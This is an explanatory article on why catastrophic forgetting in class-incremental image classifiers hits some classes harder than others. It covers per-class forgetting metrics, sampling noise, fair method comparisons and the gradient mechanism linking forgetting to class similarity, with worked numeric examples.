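# Uneven Catastrophic Forgetting: Why Some Classes Degrade More Than Others, and the Role of Similarity Between Classes

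## How a classifier trained in stages loses old classes

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of an artificial neural network to quickly lose much of what it has learned when it trains on something new. This is a problem for any classifier that must learn new categories after its first training, such as a photo-sorting program whose makers add categories every few months. The loss is rarely even, and among categories that a network learned at the same time and about equally well, some keep most of their accuracy while others lose almost all of it. One proposed reason is that learning a new category most reduces accuracy on the old categories that resemble it.

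*Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that has learned the classes "male" and "dog" and then trains on "female". Accuracy may fall on both old classes, but "male" is at greater risk because the network represents men and women in much the same way.

### Where the term comes from

The term goes back to 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. The network first learned the 17 sums that involve adding one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds, its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the first set right. *Connectionist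 models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) reported the same rapid loss of well-learned material in other networks, and none of the modifications Ratcliff tried solved the problem.

In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Unlike neural networks, they lost the first pairs only gradually. This contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to call the networks' forgetting "catastrophic", according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Researchers had already expected some interference. Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that it might be mild, because the many small changes a network makes for a new task could largely cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, but they do not.

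The network forgets because it learns the material in sequence, not because it lacks room. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both the old and the new material if training alternates between them. French traces the forgetting to the design of the networks, in which a single set of weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes, stores everything the network has learned. Shared weights allow a network to generalise from one example to another, but they also allow training on one thing to disturb what the network has learned about another.

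A network can fail a test on old material and still retain some knowledge of it. Hetherington and Seidenberg, whose work French reviews, measured how long a network took to relearn material it could no longer reproduce, and found that it often took very little time. Later studies found cases in which more of the old knowledge was lost.

### From an image to a training step

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. Most of its layers turn the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, the features. The last layer, or output layer, holds one weight vector for each class. Multiplying the features by a class's weight vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives that class's logit, a raw score with no fixed range. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

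p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_c is the logit of class c, and the sum in the denominator runs over every class in the output layer. The probabilities add up to one, so when the probability of one class rises, the combined probability of the others falls.

Suppose the network from the example has just received an output for "female" and processes its first photograph of a woman. With made-up logits of 2 for "male", 0 for "female" and −1 for "dog", softmax gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error in classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, here −ln(0.114), or about 2.2. If the network had given "female" a probability of 90%, the loss would have been about 0.1.

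Training consists of many small corrections that reduce this loss. For every weight in the network, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Training on a new group of classes takes thousands of such gradient steps, each computed on a small batch of images. If a batch contains only photographs of women, its gradient contains no information about photographs of men or dogs, but the step still changes weights that the classifier also uses to recognize men and dogs. Interference is the part of such an update that raises the loss on an old class.

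### Two settings with very different demands

Researchers study this problem in two main settings, and findings from one may not hold in the other. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) distinguish the two in *Three types of incremental learning*, along with a third in which the classes stay the same and only the conditions, such as the lighting, change.

Each stage of training is a step, and the group of classes introduced in a step is a task. Classes from earlier steps are old classes, and those introduced in the current step are new classes. In class-incremental learning, a single output layer covers every class so far, and the network must choose among all of them without information about which task an image came from. In task-incremental learning, each task has its own output layer, and the network also receives the image's task at test time.

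Suppose a network learns "male" and "dog" as its first task, then "female" and "cat" as its second. When a task-incremental network receives a photograph of a man, it is also given the label of the first task, so it chooses only between "male" and "dog" and cannot mistake the man for a woman. A class-incremental network chooses among all four classes and can make that mistake. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) gives a parallel case with handwritten digits, in which a network first learns to separate "1" from "2" and later "7" from "8". The network has to tell a "1" from a "7" only in the class-incremental setting, and it never trains on all four digits at the same time.

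In the class-incremental setting, similarity between an old and a new class can therefore do harm in two ways. It can disturb the features, and it can make both classes score highly on the same images in the output layer. The second harm does not arise when the task is known, so a finding that similar tasks are harmless, or even helpful, may not apply to a shared output layer if it comes from experiments where the task was known.

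### Fine-tuning, replay and joint training

The simplest way to add classes is plain fine-tuning, which continues training on the new classes alone. Joint training instead uses the full data of all classes at once and serves as the reference for what is achievable. Joint training is expensive, but according to van de Ven and colleagues, companies still tend to retrain their networks from scratch periodically, because updating an existing network often gives unsatisfactory results even when the old data are included. In other cases, the old data may be unavailable because of privacy, security or cost.

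Replay, also known as rehearsal, is a compromise. The training program keeps a few examples of each old class, called exemplars, and mixes them into the training on new ones. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, write the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum:

α × (loss on the exemplars) + (1 − α) × (loss on the new data)

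The weight α is typically one half. The exemplars only roughly replace the complete old training sets. Xu and colleagues follow a common practice of keeping 20 exemplars per class, so a class with 500 training images loses 96% of them before the next step. Some methods draw the same number of exemplars at random from each class. Another popular method, herding, picks the images whose features lie closest to the average for their class.

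Van de Ven and colleagues compared these options in 2022 and found large differences in accuracy. They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes and trained the same kind of network in both settings. Replay used 100 exemplars per class. The figures are test accuracies after the last step, averaged over ten runs.

| Training method | Class-incremental | Task-incremental |
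|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.7% | 61.4% |
| Replay | 37.6% | 76.4% |
| Joint training | 49.8% | 78.8% |

The absolute scores are a poor guide to what a modern classifier can do, because the network was small and its early layers were trained on another dataset and then frozen. The differences between the scores are more informative. Even joint training scores 29 points lower in the class-incremental column, because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten. That part of the gap is not due to forgetting. The 7.7% for plain fine-tuning is about what a network would score if it assigned every image to one of the ten newest classes and got roughly three quarters of those classes' own images right. In a simpler test on handwritten digits, with five tasks of two digits each, plain fine-tuning ended at 19.9%, almost exactly what a network would score if it got only the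 two newest digits right.

Results from the task-incremental setting may not carry over to the class-incremental one. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, raised task-incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.4% to 76.3%, about as much as replay did. In the class-incremental setting it reached 8.2%, barely above plain fine-tuning. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that protecting what the network learned about each task separately gives it no way to compare classes that it never trained on together. Replay does let the network compare them, though with only a few images of the old classes.

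### The datasets and the usual splits

CIFAR-100 is one of two image collections that recur in this research. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it alongside a related ten-class collection. CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 500 training images and 100 test images for each of its 100 classes. The classes are divided into 20 groups of five, including a "people" group made up of baby, boy, girl, man and woman. CIFAR-100 therefore has close equivalents of "male" and "female", but it has no dog class, and the nearest classes are wolf and fox.

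Tiny-ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-100. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, with 500 images per class for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The original release withheld the test labels, according to the software documentation in Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet*, so researchers must measure each class's accuracy on the validation images or on training images they set aside. With 50 validation images per class, a single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, compared with one point on CIFAR-100.

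Many experiments put half of the classes in the first step, to imitate a product that starts with a large dataset. On CIFAR-100, that means 50 classes first, then 10, 5 or 2 per step over 5, 10 or 25 further steps. With 10 new classes per step and 20 exemplars per old class, the network trains on 5,000 new images and 1,000 old ones in the second step. Some researchers, such as Tamajo and colleagues, use equal steps instead, introducing 10%, 20% or 50% of the classes at a time.

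The order of the classes matters as much as the size of the steps. Xu and colleagues shuffle the classes once, with a fixed random seed, before dividing them into steps. If such a shuffle puts "man" and "woman" in the same step, the network can learn the boundary between them from 500 images of each. If "woman" comes later, it has to learn that boundary from 500 images of women and perhaps 20 of men. The shuffle can therefore affect which old classes degrade, and a result from one class order may not hold for another. Tamajo and colleagues sampled from many orders partly for this reason.

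### What average accuracy leaves out

Researchers usually measure performance by average incremental accuracy. After each step, they test the network on all the classes it has learned so far, and they average the results over all steps. A network that scores 80%, 70% and 60% after three steps has an average incremental accuracy of 70%, although its final accuracy is 60%.

Researchers calculate the result for a single step differently. Adel gives every task equal weight, while testing on all images together gives every class equal weight. The results can differ noticeably when steps add different numbers of classes. If one task has 50 old classes at 60% accuracy and another has 10 new classes at 90%, averaging by task gives 75% and averaging by class gives 65%.

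Very different networks can receive the same score. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks. A network that has completely forgotten the first task and mastered the second averages 50%, and so does one that has kept the first perfectly and learned nothing of the second. The same can happen among the classes of a single task. In an invented example, two models have learned ten classes to 90% accuracy each, and both then train on "female".

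| Old class | Accuracy when first learned | Model A, after "female" | Model B, after "female" |
|---|---|---|---|
| male | 90% | 72% | 8% |
| boy | 90% | 72% | 8% |
| dog | 90% | 72% | 88% |
| seven other classes, each | 90% | 72% | 88% |
| Average of the ten | 90% | 72% | 72% |

Model A has become somewhat worse on every class, while model B has hardly changed on eight classes and is close to useless on two, so they need different repairs. Storing more exemplars for every class might help model A, but for model B most of the extra storage would go to classes that have hardly changed. Xu and colleagues say such imbalances were discovered late because the standard score is based on the assumption that classes in the same task have similar accuracies. Real networks can resemble model B more than model A. In the experiments of Tamajo and colleagues, the most and least forgotten classes typically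 differed by more than half of their original accuracy.

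## Measuring forgetting class by class, and how uneven it is

To check whether a network has model B's problem, a developer needs a table with one row for each class and one column for each step. After every step, the developer tests the network on held-out images of all the classes so far, as for average incremental accuracy, but records each class's accuracy separately. The test should wait until the step is over, because accuracy on old classes drops sharply but temporarily when a step begins, and a test in the middle can flag classes that would have recovered by the end. De Lange and colleagues named this pattern the stability gap, as Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Gentle Collapse*.

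### From accuracy to a forgetting score

Class-level forgetting compares a class's current accuracy with its accuracy at the end of the step that introduced it:

class-level forgetting = (initial accuracy − current accuracy) / initial accuracy

Xu et al. and Tamajo et al. both use this formula. A class scores 0 if its accuracy is unchanged, 1 if the network no longer gets any of its images right, and below 0 if its accuracy has improved. A class that started at 80% can score no lower than −0.25, because its accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

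Dividing by the initial accuracy puts easy and hard classes on one scale. A class that falls from 90% to 60% and a class that falls from 60% to 30% both lose 30 points, but the first loses a third of its accuracy and the second loses half. The division also makes the score unstable for classes the network never learned well. A fall from 10% to 5% gives a score of 0.5, although it may involve only five test images.

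Definitions of forgetting vary between papers, so their scores may not be comparable. *DPFormer* (2025), for example, subtracts a class's current accuracy from its best accuracy at any earlier step, without dividing the difference by anything. This version tends to overstate forgetting in long sequences, because each measurement contains some random error and the highest one is likely to be too high.

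Two further numbers describe how unevenly the forgetting falls. Tamajo and colleagues call them the forgetting range and the forgetting half-gap:

range = highest class-level forgetting − lowest class-level forgetting

half-gap = mean forgetting of the worse half of the old classes − mean forgetting of the better half

The range depends on only two classes, while the half-gap uses all of them. Both are zero when every class has lost the same share of its accuracy, even if that share is all of it, so neither is very informative without the mean forgetting.

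### A worked example with six classes

Suppose a network learns six classes in its first step and "woman", "girl" and "pear" in its second. Each class has 100 test images. The figures in this example are invented.

| Old class | Initial accuracy | Current accuracy | Class-level forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 80% | 32% | 0.60 |
| boy | 70% | 42% | 0.40 |
| apple | 80% | 52% | 0.35 |
| wolf | 80% | 68% | 0.15 |
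| bus | 80% | 76% | 0.05 |
| cloud | 80% | 84% | −0.05 |

The mean forgetting is 0.25, and the range is 0.60 − (−0.05) = 0.65. The worse half (man, boy and apple) has a mean of 0.45 and the better half 0.05, so the half-gap is 0.40. The average accuracy falls from 78% to 59%.

A confusion matrix shows which wrong answers the network gives for each class. It has a row for each true class and a column for each answer the network can give. The version below combines all wrong answers that name another old class.

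| True class | Right | Another old class | "woman" | "girl" | "pear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 32 | 14 | 45 | 7 | 2 |
| boy | 42 | 16 | 9 | 32 | 1 |
| apple | 52 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 34 |
| wolf | 68 | 20 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| bus | 76 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| cloud | 84 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Before the second step, the network misclassified 20 photographs of men, all as other old classes. It now misclassifies 14 as other old classes and 54 as new ones, including 45 as "woman", so the new classes account for the whole net loss on "man". Of the 62 images from old classes that the network labels "woman", 54 show men or boys. Of the 49 that it labels "pear", 34 show apples.

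New images far outnumber exemplars in replay, so the output layer tends to develop larger weights and biases for the newer classes. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) call this task-recency bias in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*. A network with a strong task-recency bias would show a different pattern, losing images from every row to every new column. The row for "wolf" looks a little like that, with 12 errors scattered over three new classes unrelated to wolves. The rows for "man", "boy" and "apple" do not, because each loses most of its images to one new class.

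### Separating a harder problem from lost learning

A class can lose accuracy even if the network forgets nothing. A network that knows "boy" but not "girl" can classify a photograph of a boy correctly just by recognising a child. Once "girl" is also a possible answer, it has to tell boys from girls, and at 32 by 32 pixels some photographs may not contain enough detail. Accuracy on "boy" would then fall even if the network had trained on all nine classes together from the start. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) points out that the usual forgetting measures wrongly count this growing difficulty as forgetting, so it relies mainly on average accuracy.

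Joint training provides a way to separate the two causes. The developer measures each old class's accuracy in a jointly trained network of the same kind, and the drop then splits into two parts:

initial − current = (initial − joint) + (joint − current)

The first part is the loss that comes with the larger problem. The second is the additional loss from learning the classes in sequence. Applied to the example, with invented accuracies for joint training, the split looks like this:

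| Old class | Initial | Joint | Current | Loss from harder problem | Loss from sequential training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 80% | 68% | 32% | 12 | 36 |
| boy | 70% | 48% | 42% | 22 | 6 |
| apple | 80% | 76% | 52% | 4 | 24 |
| wolf | 80% | 79% | 68% | 1 | 11 |
| bus | 80% | 80% | 76% | 0 | 4 |
| cloud | 80% | 82% | 84% | −2 | −2 |

The split shows that "boy" and "apple" have different problems, although they look alike in the earlier tables, where both lost 28 points and most of their images to a single new class. A better way of training in steps could recover up to 24 points on "apple" but only about 6 on "boy", which would instead need sharper images or a stronger network. "Man" could gain the most from better training in steps.

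Published results give a rough idea of how large the two parts are. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks of ten classes. Its average accuracy after the last task was 66.8% when it could replay all the old images, and about 40.6% when it had 20 exemplars per class. In the survey's experiments on the same ten-task split, the baseline networks had 80.7% accuracy after the first task. These figures suggest a loss of about 14 points from the growing problem and 26 from the missing data. The estimate is approximate because the starting figure comes from separate experiments and covers just the first ten classes.

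Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues propose a test that takes less compute because it needs no joint training. It removes the scores of all classes that arrived after a chosen step and checks which of the remaining classes scores highest. In the example, the developer would delete the scores for "woman", "girl" and "pear" and test the six old classes again. If accuracy on "man" were then 74%, the network could still tell men from boys, wolves and buses almost as well as before, and nearly all of the lost accuracy would come from mistaking men for the new classes.

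By this measure, they found that forgetting was not the main cause of low accuracy in networks with replay. This is consistent with the 26-point gap above, because their measure counts only the loss of distinctions among the earlier classes, and much of the gap can come from distinctions between old and new classes that the network never learned properly. In their illustration, colour is enough to separate the classes within each task, but separating all four classes also requires shape. A network that has learned only colour can remember everything it learned and still be unable to separate all four. To explain why accuracy on "man" falls when "woman" is added, the test with deleted scores is useful only alongside the ordinary test, because deleting the scores removes the competition between classes that causes the errors.

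### When accuracy has reached zero

Some classes fall to 0%, and accuracy then gives no further information about them. One such class may be close to recovery and another may be almost completely gone. Anwar and colleagues propose six alternative scores that use the network's full set of softmax probabilities and require no change to training. Two of them matter most here. For a single image, with C classes in total, they are:

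true-label rank score = 1 − (rank of the true class − 1) / (C − 1)

confusion margin = 1 + probability of the true class − highest probability of any class

The rank is 1 if the true class has the highest probability, 2 if one class is ahead of it, and so on. Each class's score is an average over its test images, and both scores equal 1 when every image is classified correctly.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with two networks that choose among four classes. Both misclassify the same image, which belongs to the first class.

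- Model A gives the four classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01. The true class is second, so its rank score is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, and its confusion margin is 1 + 0.48 − 0.49, or 0.99.
- Model B gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. The true class is last, so its rank score is 0, and its confusion margin is 1 + 0.05 − 0.70, or 0.35.

They then tested the scores on a network that learned CIFAR-100 in five tasks of 20 classes, with a replay memory of 2,000 images. In 31 measurements, a class had 0% accuracy. The middle half of those measurements had confusion margins between 0.32 and 0.50, and the highest margin was 0.85. The median rank score was 0.65, and the middle half were between 0.60 and 0.76. The network's outputs can therefore differ a good deal between classes at 0% accuracy, though this evidence comes from one experimental setup.

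The confusion margin is the harder of the two to interpret. In the same measurements, the average probability of the true class was almost always close to zero, with the middle half of values between 0.00 and 0.01. The margin is then roughly one minus the highest probability, so margins of 0.32 and 0.50 mean that the top wrong class has an average probability of about 0.68 and 0.50, respectively. The differences mostly reflect how confident the network is in its wrong answers. A network that spreads its probability across many classes would get a high margin even if it had completely forgotten the class being measured.

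The rank score is a better guide to remaining knowledge, provided that C counts only the classes learned so far. If the output layer contains all 100 classes after the second of five tasks, 60 of them have had no training images and will normally have very low probabilities. An old class that ranks last among the 40 learned classes would then still have a rank score of about 0.61. Anwar and colleagues also use these scores to choose which exemplars to replay.

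### How uneven forgetting is in practice

The first report of imbalanced forgetting was a plot by Xu and colleagues. They trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on ten more at a time, using LUCIR. This 2019 replay method was designed to limit the advantage that new classes gain from larger weights in the output layer. In the plot, the final accuracies of the first 50 classes are highly uneven under LUCIR, while the same classes have fairly similar accuracies under joint training.

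Xu and colleagues use joint-training accuracies in place of accuracy just after learning. The two differ, since joint training covers all 100 classes. The comparison still works well for this purpose, because the difference between the two curves is the accuracy lost to sequential training and excludes the loss from having more classes to tell apart. Tamajo and colleagues object that the study does not measure how large the imbalance is, and that it uses only one class order and one number of exemplars.

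To fill these gaps, they varied three things in their own experiments:

- **Dataset:** CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet.
- **Step size:** 10%, 20% or 50% of the classes per step.
- **Replay:** the network kept 8%, 20% or 40% of each old class's training images, which is 40, 100 or 200 exemplars.

For every combination, they drew 40 training runs at random, with different class orders and seeds, and measured forgetting after the second step. They did the same for the third step, except where steps of 50% had already used up all the classes. That makes 360 second steps and 240 third steps for each dataset, or 1,200 steps across the datasets. Every old class had the same number of exemplars, and they trained with plain replay, without the corrections that methods such as LUCIR add.

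| Dataset and step | Mean range | Mean half-gap |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, second step | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, third step | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, second step | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, third step | 0.71 | 0.27 |

A half-gap of 0.25 means, for example, that the worse half of the classes loses 50% of its accuracy on average while the better half loses 25%. In 12% of the steps, the least-forgotten class had higher accuracy than when the network first learned it, but the average gain in those cases was only 0.04 on the forgetting scale.

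More replay reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. In the second steps on CIFAR-100, the mean half-gap was 0.31 with 40 exemplars per class, 0.27 with 100 and 0.19 with 200. Experiments commonly use only 20 exemplars per class, half the smallest memory tested here, so their imbalance may be larger. The range does not always shrink with more replay. When half of Tiny-ImageNet arrived in the second step, the mean range was 0.76 with the least replay, 0.86 with the middle amount and 0.74 with the most. A likely reason is that with very little replay, even the better classes lose much of their accuracy, which leaves less room for a gap.

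### How much of the spread is sampling noise

A test set is a sample, so part of any measured difference between classes is due to chance. If a network's accuracy over all possible images of a class is p, its measured accuracy on n test images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, and about 7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 50.

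This matters because the range and the half-gap always compare the highest scores with the lowest. Suppose 50 classes have all lost the same share of their accuracy. Their measured scores will still differ, and if the errors are normally distributed, the expected range is about 4.5 standard errors and the expected half-gap about 1.6. Averaging over hundreds of steps does not remove this bias, because noise raises both numbers at every step.

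The following check is this reference's own calculation. It assumes that accuracy on every old class truly falls from 80% to 50%, a forgetting score of 0.375. If the errors in the two accuracies are independent, the standard error of that score is about 0.07 on CIFAR-100 and 0.10 on Tiny-ImageNet. The true noise may be somewhat smaller, because both tests use the same images and their errors are probably not quite independent. The table compares the result with the second-step measurements of Tamajo and colleagues.

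| Dataset | Old classes | Range: noise alone | Range: measured | Half-gap: noise alone | Half-gap: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 40 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

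(The three measured ranges for Tiny-ImageNet average 0.67, slightly less than the overall 0.70 in the same paper.)

The measured values are well above what noise alone would produce, so the imbalance is real, but noise still inflates them considerably, especially on Tiny-ImageNet. The squares of the real differences and the noise add, so we can roughly correct for noise by subtracting the square of the noise value from the square of the measured half-gap and taking the square root. This gives about 0.23 on CIFAR-100 and 0.22 on Tiny-ImageNet.

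The correction casts doubt on two of the paper's secondary conclusions. Tamajo and colleagues infer from the higher values on Tiny-ImageNet that the imbalance grows with the difficulty of the problem, but the difference in the half-gap disappears after the correction. They also conclude that the imbalance increases from step to step, because the mean range rises while the half-gap hardly moves. But the third step has twice as many old classes as the second, and the gap between the highest and lowest of 20 values is normally larger than between the highest and lowest of ten. With steps of ten classes on CIFAR-100, the mean range rose from 0.50 to 0.57. Doubling the number of classes should raise it to about 0.61 even if the spread of forgetting stayed the same. The half-gap depends much less on the number of classes, so it is better for comparing steps or datasets.

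Noise also affects the list of vulnerable classes. The class with the worst score probably did lose a lot of accuracy, but chance in the test images probably made the loss look larger, so the class will tend to look less bad on new images. A simple precaution is to use half the test images to pick the worst classes and the other half to measure how much they have lost. Apparent improvements call for the same caution. For a class whose accuracy stays at 85%, the standard error of the forgetting score on CIFAR-100 is about 0.06, so an average gain of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

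Testing on more images does not remove the randomness in training. Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds may forget different classes, and only repeated training can show how far they agree. Daga and Ramu (2026) studied a related question in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, though for single images and without adding new classes. They counted a training image as forgotten when the network classified it correctly after one pass through the data and incorrectly after the next. They ranked images by how quickly the network forgot them and compared the rankings from runs that differed only in the seed. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.59. Rankings of whole classes may well be more stable, since each class averages over many images, but a developer should check this before designing a remedy based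 on the ranking from a single run.

A convenient way to compare two runs is to list the worst half of the classes in each, then divide the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. Two unrelated lists would score about 0.33 on average, which Daga and Ramu use as the baseline for their own comparisons. For lists of the worst tenth, the baseline is about 0.05.

### Comparing two training methods fairly

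A test of whether a new training method protects "man" better than the old one should change as little else as possible. Both methods should start from the same network after the first step and use the same class order, exemplars and random seeds. Sharing the starting network also prevents differences in initial accuracy from making the forgetting scores misleading. For example, if one method takes a class from 90% to 60% and another takes it from 70% to 56%, the second has the lower forgetting score, 0.20 against 0.33, but also the lower final accuracy.

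Testing a single class order is not enough, because accuracy can vary widely with the order. *The Lie of the Average* (Lai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested all 90 ways of dividing six CIFAR-100 classes into three successive pairs, and with one training method the easiest and hardest orders differed by up to 20% in accuracy. If the accuracies follow a bell-shaped distribution, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of around 4 points, so an average over the usual three random orders could easily be off by 2 points or more. Many published improvements are no larger than that. When comparing two methods, it helps to use the same orders for both, because an order that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and much of the variation cancels out in the difference between their results.

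The same pairing works for single images. McNemar's test, which Daga and Ramu use on shared test sets, ignores images that both networks get right or both get wrong. Suppose the new method gets 14 photographs of men right that the old one gets wrong, and gets five wrong that the old one gets right. That is a gain of 9 points on a class with 100 test images, yet a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With 50 old classes, a few such gains will appear even if the methods are equally good, so the developer needs to correct for multiple comparisons. The test also compares only two trained networks, so conclusions about the methods require several seeds. Three may be too few, since Daga and Ramu estimate that with three seeds per method, their experiments could not detect differences smaller than about four accuracy points.

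Finally, the comparison has to include the new classes, because a method can protect "man" by failing to learn "woman". A network that learned nothing in the second step would have perfect scores for forgetting, range and half-gap. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) calls this inability to learn new material intransigence and introduces a measure of it alongside one for forgetting. The trade-off is especially direct in the class-incremental setting, because switching the prediction for an ambiguous photograph from "woman" back to "man" raises accuracy on "man" if the switch is correct and lowers accuracy on "woman" if it is wrong. If accuracy on "man" rises from 32% to 50% while accuracy on "woman" falls from 85% to 60%, the new method has mainly moved errors from one class to the other.

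## How one training step on a new class lowers a similar old class

In the six-class example, the network labelled 45 of the 100 test photographs of men as "woman", but only three of the photographs of buses. Such a difference can begin with a single update to the output layer, and its size is easy to calculate.

### The update at the output layer

Let x be a photograph of a woman and h(x) its features. Each class c has a weight vector w_c, and its logit z_c is the product w_c · h(x). The cross-entropy loss for this photograph is:

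loss = −ln p_new(x) = ln Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_new

If the logit of an old class c rises slightly, the loss rises at the rate exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j). This is p_c(x), the probability that the network wrongly assigns to class c. If the new class's logit rises, the loss falls at the rate 1 − p_new(x). Each logit depends on its weight vector through h(x), so the gradients are:

gradient for w_c (old class) = p_c(x) h(x)

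gradient for w_new = −(1 − p_new(x)) h(x)

Subtracting these gradients, scaled by the learning rate η, takes some of the woman's features out of every old class's weight vector and adds them to the new class's. This also affects photographs that played no part in the update. On a photograph u of a man, the logits change as follows:

change in old class c's logit = −η p_c(x) h(x)·h(u)

change in the new class's logit = +η (1 − p_new(x)) h(x)·h(u)

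The lead of class c over the new class therefore falls by η [p_c(x) + 1 − p_new(x)] h(x)·h(u). Old classes differ in confusion, p_c(x), which measures how far the network mistakes the new image for class c, and in overlap, h(x)·h(u), which measures how much the features of the new and old images have in common. Confusion and overlap tend to rise together, because long training tends to align each class's weight vector with the average features of that class. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) reports the same alignment in networks trained in steps. But confusion affects only the old class's logit, while overlap multiplies the changes to both logits, so an old class's lead can shrink even if the network never mistakes a new image for that class.

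### A worked example with two old classes

Suppose each image has a feature vector with only two entries, which is (1, 0) for old class A, (0, 1) for old class B and (0.90, 0.44) for the new class. The new class is therefore closer to A than to B. The weight vectors are (2.22, 0) for A, (−0.98, 2) for B and (0, 0) for the new class. For an image of the new class, the logits are then 2, 0 and 0, and softmax gives A a probability of 79% and the other two 11% each. The table shows the effect of one training step with a learning rate of 1.

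| | Old class A | Old class B |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Overlap | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Fall in the old class's logit | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| Rise in the new class's logit | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Total fall in the old class's lead | 1.51 | 0.44 |
| Lead before the update | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| Lead after one update | 0.71 | 1.56 |
| Lead after a second update | −0.31 | 1.22 |

After two updates, the network classifies the new image correctly, but it also assigns images of A to the new class. It still classifies images of B correctly. In the first update, A's lead falls 3.4 times as far as B's. The difference in overlap contributes a factor of about 2.0, and the difference in confusion contributes a factor of about 1.7. Learning rates in practice are usually 0.1 or less, so real training spreads these changes over many updates.

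Most of B's loss comes from the rise of the new class, and hardly any comes from confusion. This kind of loss can affect every old class. In a standard ResNet, a common type of image network, no feature can be negative, so the overlap between two images is never below zero. Most output layers also add an adjustable constant to each logit, and the update raises the new class's constant regardless of the features. Both effects favour the new class on old images in general, which may explain part of the task-recency bias.

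Replaying an exemplar of A counteracts this loss, but only weakly at first. Before the first update, the network gives the exemplar an 87% probability of being A, so the exemplar's gradient would restore only about 0.22 of the 1.51 lost from A's lead. Replay's effect grows as that probability falls.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) derives the corresponding result for a whole step in which only the output layer trains. The change in an old image's logits is a sum over all the new training images, where each term is that image's overlap with the old image multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the new image's logits. If all the overlaps are zero, the old logits stay the same however much the weights change. Overlap alone does not guarantee forgetting, since further training on the same images with the same labels has the greatest possible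 overlap and does no harm.

### The angle between two gradients

A similar calculation covers all the weights of a network at once. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (Park, Kim and Whang, 2024) illustrates it with two-number inputs drawn from three normal distributions, centred on (−2, −2) for Class 0, (2, 4) for Class 1 and (4, 2) for Class 2. The centre of Class 2 is 2.8 units from that of Class 1 and 7.2 units from that of Class 0. The model learned Classes 0 and 1 first, then Class 2 with a small replay memory. As accuracy on Class 2 rose, accuracy on Class 1 fell sharply, while accuracy on Class 0 stayed stable.

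Park and colleagues then compared the average gradients of the three classes. The gradient for Class 2 was 127° from the gradient for Class 1 and 88° from the gradient for Class 0. When the angle is more than 90°, the two gradients partly oppose each other, so an update that lowers the loss on one class raises it on the other. When the angle is close to 90°, the update has little effect on the other class. In the example with A and B, the angles before the first update are 147° and 93°.

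Their lemma expresses this as a formula. For a group of old images G and a new training example d:

new loss on G ≈ old loss on G − η × (gradient of the loss on G) · (gradient of the loss on d)

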